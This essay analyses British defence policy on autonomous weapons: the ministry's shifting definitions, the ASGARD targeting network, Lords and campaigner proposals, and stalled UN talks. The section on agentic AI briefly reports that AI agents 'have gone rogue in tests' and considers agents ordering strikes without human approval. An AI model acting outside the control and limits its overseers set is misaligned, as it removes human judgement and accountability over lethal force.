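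General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the review, prefers to call it a "digital kill web". He told MPs that it would gather data from satellites, drones, phones and much else, then help with decisions, "including ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems", under human supervision. In his 2018 report, Burt quoted Barrons as saying that the temptation to have autonomous weapons would be "terrific", because they would be cheaper and more effective and would keep soldiers out of danger.

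The government's Defence Investment Plan, published in summer 2026, set out £298 billion of military spending over four years. Drone Wars UK lists £5 billion for drones, over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web. The ministry expects to spend a further £17 billion on the targeting web and its wider digital systems between 2030 and 2035. StormFighter, an armed drone that will fly ahead of crewed jets and carry extra missiles, gets an initial £300 million. *UK Defence Investment Plan*, by the defence news publisher Shephard, also reports a heavy emphasis on uncrewed systems and a national programme for combat drones.

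These sums are far larger than anything in Burt's survey, but they do not measure spending on autonomous weapons. The money for drones will also pay for aircraft that people fly remotely, and military AI covers much more than targeting. Drone Wars UK has published a list of 26 military AI programmes, which it believes to be the first of its kind, but this should not be read as a list of autonomous weapons either. It includes ASGARD and the navy's STARTLE, but also a cyber warfare project and a virtual assistant for the crew of a future fighter. The ministry refused to give any details of Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon, three air force programmes on the list.

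### Proposing a target and attacking it

ASGARD is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition as long as a person decides on each attack, no matter how much of the searching, identifying and ranking the software does. A much simpler machine can meet the definition. POST, Parliament's office for research on science and technology, describes fixed guns on Israel's borders that can automatically aim and fire at approaching people or vehicles.

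Drone Wars UK doubts that the person's decision will mean much. Its director, Chris Cole, argued in comments reported by Computer Weekly that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability" and would inevitably kill more civilians. Palantir, an American company whose software armed forces use for targeting, says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Drone Wars UK replied in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that people trust computers too readily. It quoted a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that matching possible targets to known sites, which once took weeks or months, had taken days. More than a thousand potential targets had needed reassessment and approval.

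This is a strong objection to relying on a person's approval as a safeguard, and it applies to ASGARD if commanders have only seconds to decide. But that haste would not make ASGARD an autonomous weapon, because a hurried officer who approves a bad target has still made a decision. Someone can slow the process down, add staff or hold the officer to account, whereas software that attacks without waiting for approval leaves no such decision to improve.

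The difference may not last. Drone Wars UK cites a report in The i Paper that ASGARD could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical considerations changed. Marrison had said much the same about Taranis nine years earlier, but Taranis was a prototype that nobody meant to put into production, while ASGARD is an operational programme with a large budget. Unlike most of the research in Burt's survey, ASGARD might need little more than a change of rules and settings to run without a person.

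DART 250, one of the drones in the Estonian trial, may already be closer to meeting the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon than the software that directs it. It is a jet-powered attack drone with a range of 250 kilometres, and its manufacturer says its seeker lets it home in on jamming equipment and destroy it. If its crew chooses a particular jammer before launch, a person has selected the target. If they send it to find whatever is jamming in an area, the drone selects the target itself, as the Brimstone missile does in its indirect mode. Critics of military AI pay more attention to the targeting software, but the existing definitions depend on details such as whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

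### Is the 2017 standard still futuristic?

According to Drone Wars UK, the ministry also plans to use agentic AI, meaning software that plans and carries out the steps towards a broad goal using the tools available to it. The plan is part of the work on a new Digital Warfighter Group for "deploying digital and conventional war fighters on operations side-by-side".

Much of the ministry's 2017 definition now describes ordinary commercial software. AI agents can choose among several courses of action without supervision. A user often knows what an agent is trying to achieve but not what it will do next, much as the ministry expected with autonomous aircraft. Agents can also work from the purpose of an instruction. If an agent were ordered to stop a convoy from reaching a bridge and then received a report that the convoy had turned back, it could work out that an attack no longer served any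 purpose.

The requirement for "appropriate" action is the hardest to satisfy. Drone Wars UK points out that agents have gone rogue in tests, and an agent that reasons well about a written report may still misread a blurred image of a road. No one has shown that an AI agent has the self-awareness that the ministry mentioned in 2010 and 2011, but the 2017 text did not require it or specify how often a machine had to be right.

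An agent that only drafts plans for a headquarters is not a weapon, however much it understands, and Drone Wars UK does not report that the ministry wants agents to fire anything. But if the ministry connected such an agent to the Digital Targeting Web and let it order strikes, the ministry would come close to building the kind of weapon it had promised not to build. The pledge restricted almost nothing for years, and by 2026 it would have begun to rule out something the armed forces could build, but the ministry had already withdrawn the definition the pledge depended on.

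## What changed when the ministry dropped its definition

The ministry dropped its definition without an announcement. British policy on autonomous weapons now rests on the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a June 2022 statement on military AI with a one-page annex on such weapons. In it, the ministry repeated its "no intention" pledge in the same words as in 2017 but did not mention the 2017 doctrine or offer a new definition. Campaigners noted on 15 June that the old definition was gone, so it was no longer policy by then, regardless of when the ministry formally withdrew the doctrine.

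### The 2022 standard

The ministry replaced a test of what the machine understands with a test of what people do. Any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets must now have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry argued that live supervision would sometimes be a needless handicap. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, for example, may need a defence that fires faster than a person can react.

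In 2017 the ministry would have classed a drone that searches a valley for tanks and destroys them as automated, so the pledge would not have applied. Since 2022 the policy has covered such a drone because it chooses its own targets, however simple its software. The ministry could still use the drone if officers set suitable limits on where it flew and what it attacked, but the ministry would have to explain how people controlled it and who was responsible for it. This policy is closer to the 2011 promise, which also depended on human intervention.

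The ministry kept one idea from the old definition, that only people are moral agents. It had used this idea to decide which weapons count as autonomous, and now used it to explain why a person must always be accountable for a weapon. It described autonomy more modestly, as deciding and acting towards goals "within defined parameters", which is close to NATO's definition.

*New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* (Moyes, 2022) gave the first reaction of the British members of Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign. UNA-UK published the same statement as *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. The campaigners welcomed the Ministry of Defence's decision to drop the old "sci-fi-esque" wording, which had directed concern towards machines that might never exist and away from weapons close to production. But they thought that the new standard "could mean almost anything". The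 ministry had not mentioned any limits on how long or over what area a weapon may operate, nor had it said whether users must understand what will trigger an attack or whether a machine may fire at people. Moyes sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, which might have raised these points, but the ministry acknowledged that the panel had no part in its policy on autonomous weapons.

In February 2024, the Ministry of Defence gave more detail in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The relevant context includes a weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of its behaviour. A battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. "Human involvement" means qualified people using their judgement to direct or limit the weapon at any point in its life, from design and testing to the investigation of an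 attack. Some of these people will be far from the units that use the weapon.

These examples are sensible. They show that a city calls for more human involvement than the open sea, but they don't set a minimum for either place.

### Burt's wider definition

Drone Wars UK responded to the policy mainly in *Fine words, Few assurances*, a short paper from December 2022 with no named author. In the post launching the paper, the group called the ministry's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". It repeated some of Burt's 2018 arguments and accused the ministry of having "ticked a box" on ethics, a charge Burt made again under his own name four months later. The group did not complain in the post about the missing definition.

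In April 2023, Burt proposed a definition of autonomous weapons in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. He had used the Red Cross definition in 2018, but he now followed Article 36 and applied the term to "a broad range of technologies" that use armed force after a computer has processed data from sensors.

This definition is wider than the Red Cross one because it does not depend on who selected the target. Read literally, it includes a missile that steers itself by radar towards a vehicle the pilot has picked out, which the Red Cross definition excludes. Burt could accept such a broad category because he did not want to ban everything in it. He proposed a treaty banning weapons that target people, such as sentry guns, and weapons that people cannot effectively control. A weapon might be uncontrollable because it sets its own goals, acts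 too fast or works in a way nobody can explain. Automated air defences would remain legal, with rules meant to keep them under meaningful human control.

The proposal fixes a weakness in Burt's 2018 report, which made no exception for defensive guns such as Phalanx, but it creates others. Burt would also ban weapons whose "target profiles", the patterns they use to identify targets, come from machine learning, which most modern image recognition depends on. Combined with such a wide definition, this rule could outlaw a drone whose operator chose a particular tank and whose software only kept it in view.

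Burt named speed among the causes of several air-defence disasters, including two in 2003 in which American Patriot batteries attacked friendly aircraft. Yet a gun that must stop a hypersonic missile has to act faster than its crew can. Burt put air defences among the weapons to regulate, but his rule against weapons too fast to control could ban some of them. That depends on whether limits set in advance can amount to meaningful control, which he did not settle.

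Burt argues that meaningful human control requires a person who oversees the weapon, understands how it functions and is aware of the consequences of using it "in a given situation". The last condition matters because an engineer who sets a limit years earlier cannot know what the situation will be. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but said that it achieved this "through context-appropriate human involvement", which was its own standard. The ministry also agreed that operators need enough training to understand a weapon's limits, which is part of what Burt wanted.

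### The Lords' definitions and the government's refusal

The committee reported in December 2023, after hearing 35 witnesses and receiving nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK. It criticised Britain's lack of a definition, which it said made it harder for the country to form a meaningful policy and take a full part in international talks. Another Lords committee had criticised Britain's earlier definition in 2018.

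It proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in functions such as identifying and attacking targets. The first definition is close to the American one and would cover the Brimstone missile in its indirect mode, so adopting it would have meant rewording the pledge. The second is broad enough to cover much of a modern arsenal.

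The Ministry of Defence replied that it did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time". It said its priority was to maximise military capability. People in the debate tended to treat any official definition as "the starting point for a new legal instrument" banning some weapons. With Russia at war in Ukraine, the ministry considered this a threat to British defence interests. It also expected hostile states to use legal agreements to hold back legitimate research while developing unsafe weapons themselves.

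The ministry objected more specifically that the committee's definitions depend on what a weapon could do, not what its owner allows it to do. A drone's software might be able to choose and attack targets even though its owner has disabled that function or forbidden crews to use it. The ministry feared that a ban could catch "even systems prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice", which it called an unacceptable constraint. It saw no need for such a ban, because existing law already prohibited the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. It added that a definition alone could not determine whether a particular weapon was lawful.

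The ministry added that it did not think the committee wanted a definition in order to start a ban. The fear that a definition would be used that way had some basis, though, because the committee had called for a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons and said that those unable to comply with the laws of war should be prohibited.

### Weapons that could act alone but are not allowed to

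In *Proceed in Harmony*, an unsigned post from the same month, Drone Wars UK said the "real reason" for the refusal was fear of a treaty. It called the appeal to existing law "rather unconvincing" but did not explain why. It read the ministry's reference to Russia as a claim that adopting a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to attack, and asked, "Really?" That reading was unfair, because the ministry was worried about the ban that might follow a definition. The group did not answer the ministry's best argument, which was about weapons with unused capabilities.

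In his evidence from the previous year, Burt wrote that an operator approves each attack by some new weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere, but that "technical upgrades" could remove the need for approval. Disabling a function is a weak safeguard if the owner can switch it back on during a war, when the temptation to do so is strongest. A definition based on capability at least lets the public know which weapons could attack without an operator's approval.

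The wording of the pledge also counts against the ministry, because it covers the weapons Britain possesses or develops as well as how British forces use them. People cannot check a promise about which weapons Britain has without some test of what those weapons can do.

But the ministry was right that a ban based only on capability could go too far. If crews always choose Brimstone's target themselves, giving up the missile because of a mode they never use would be a large sacrifice for little gain in human control. A government can avoid this by defining autonomous weapons by what they can do and restricting how its forces use them, much as the United States already does. A definition therefore does not have to be the first step towards a ban.

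The argument from existing law is harder to judge. Burt had argued that armies would use autonomous weapons in ways its drafters never foresaw, and that powerful states stretch the law by breaking it and then justifying what they did. The ministry took a strict position in 2022, writing that using weapons without context-appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the basic principles of the laws of war. If so, a treaty that banned only those weapons would not deprive British forces of anything they may lawfully use now. The ministry's real objection must be that a treaty would go further than existing law, which is a reason to negotiate its wording carefully.

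### A standard that outsiders cannot apply

In 2018 Burt complained that the ministry's definition was so demanding that no weapon could meet it. Since 2022 the complaint has been that outsiders cannot tell which weapons the ministry counts as autonomous. The pledge still has some meaning. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (May 2026), the government described fully autonomous weapons as those operating "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability" and said that no state should develop or deploy them.

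That definition is circular in practice, because the ministry decides how much human involvement the context requires. Once it has approved the arrangements for a weapon, that weapon does not count as fully autonomous.

| Wording | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does it cover Brimstone in indirect mode? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent | No | Britain would not develop it |
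| The ministry, since 2022 ("fully") | It operates without context-appropriate human involvement | No, if the ministry considers the involvement sufficient | Britain would not develop it |
| The Lords committee, 2023 ("fully") | It can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force by itself | Yes | Nothing automatic |
| Burt, 2023 | It uses force after a computer processes sensor data | Yes | A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest |

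In a 2026 post about the companies working on ASGARD, the army's targeting network, Drone Wars UK called the human-involvement standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is slightly overstated, because a weapon that nobody supervised and for which nobody had set limits would clearly fail the standard. The standard is unclear for weapons with more human involvement than that, because the ministry has published factors to consider but no threshold.

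Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that the armed forces needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He insisted that this was consistent with government policy. He was probably right, since the ministry had said in 2022 that setting a weapon's limits beforehand could be enough human involvement. Carns also said that some existing British missiles "can fly forward and identify targets and strike them", which would make them autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition. The newspaper reported that some officials wanted to go further and make human involvement optional, which would break with the 2022 policy.

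The ministry has defined autonomy for other purposes. In February 2026 it began a review of the rules on testing and using uncrewed and autonomous systems. It defined autonomous systems as those that "can sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making", according to *Call for evidence* (2026), a notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Its stated aim, in the Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), was an environment "as permissive and simple as possible" that would allow fast delivery and innovation. The ministry's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) uses the phrase "autonomous fighter jets", which would have contradicted the 2017 doctrine.

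The ministry may reasonably want to word the definition that settles which safety rules apply differently from the one that settles which weapons Britain has renounced, because more depends on the second. But it can no longer say that "autonomous" is too confusing for official use. It also promised "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use in the investment plan, and these would be an obvious place to state the minimum human involvement it will accept.

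### The talks at the United Nations

Britain has also been reluctant to seek an international definition. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence wrote that states would struggle to agree on definitions of full or partial autonomy. It preferred to develop norms for using these weapons and to identify the characteristics that would make a weapon unable to comply with the laws of war. Drone Wars UK noted that Britain supported a United Nations resolution in November 2023 on the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons, but reported in July 2025 that Britain still opposed negotiating a legally binding agreement.

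States came close to starting those negotiations in November 2026, at a five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference works by consensus, and Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. In the early hours of the last morning, Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its content and legal force open. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

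Britain therefore cannot expect an internationally agreed definition soon. The outcome also weakens its main reason for not adopting its own. Under the consensus rule, the Geneva talks could not turn a British definition into a ban unless Britain agreed. Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, where Britain would have no veto. Britain could decline to sign the resulting treaty, but it would then face political pressure to join whether or not it had its own definition.
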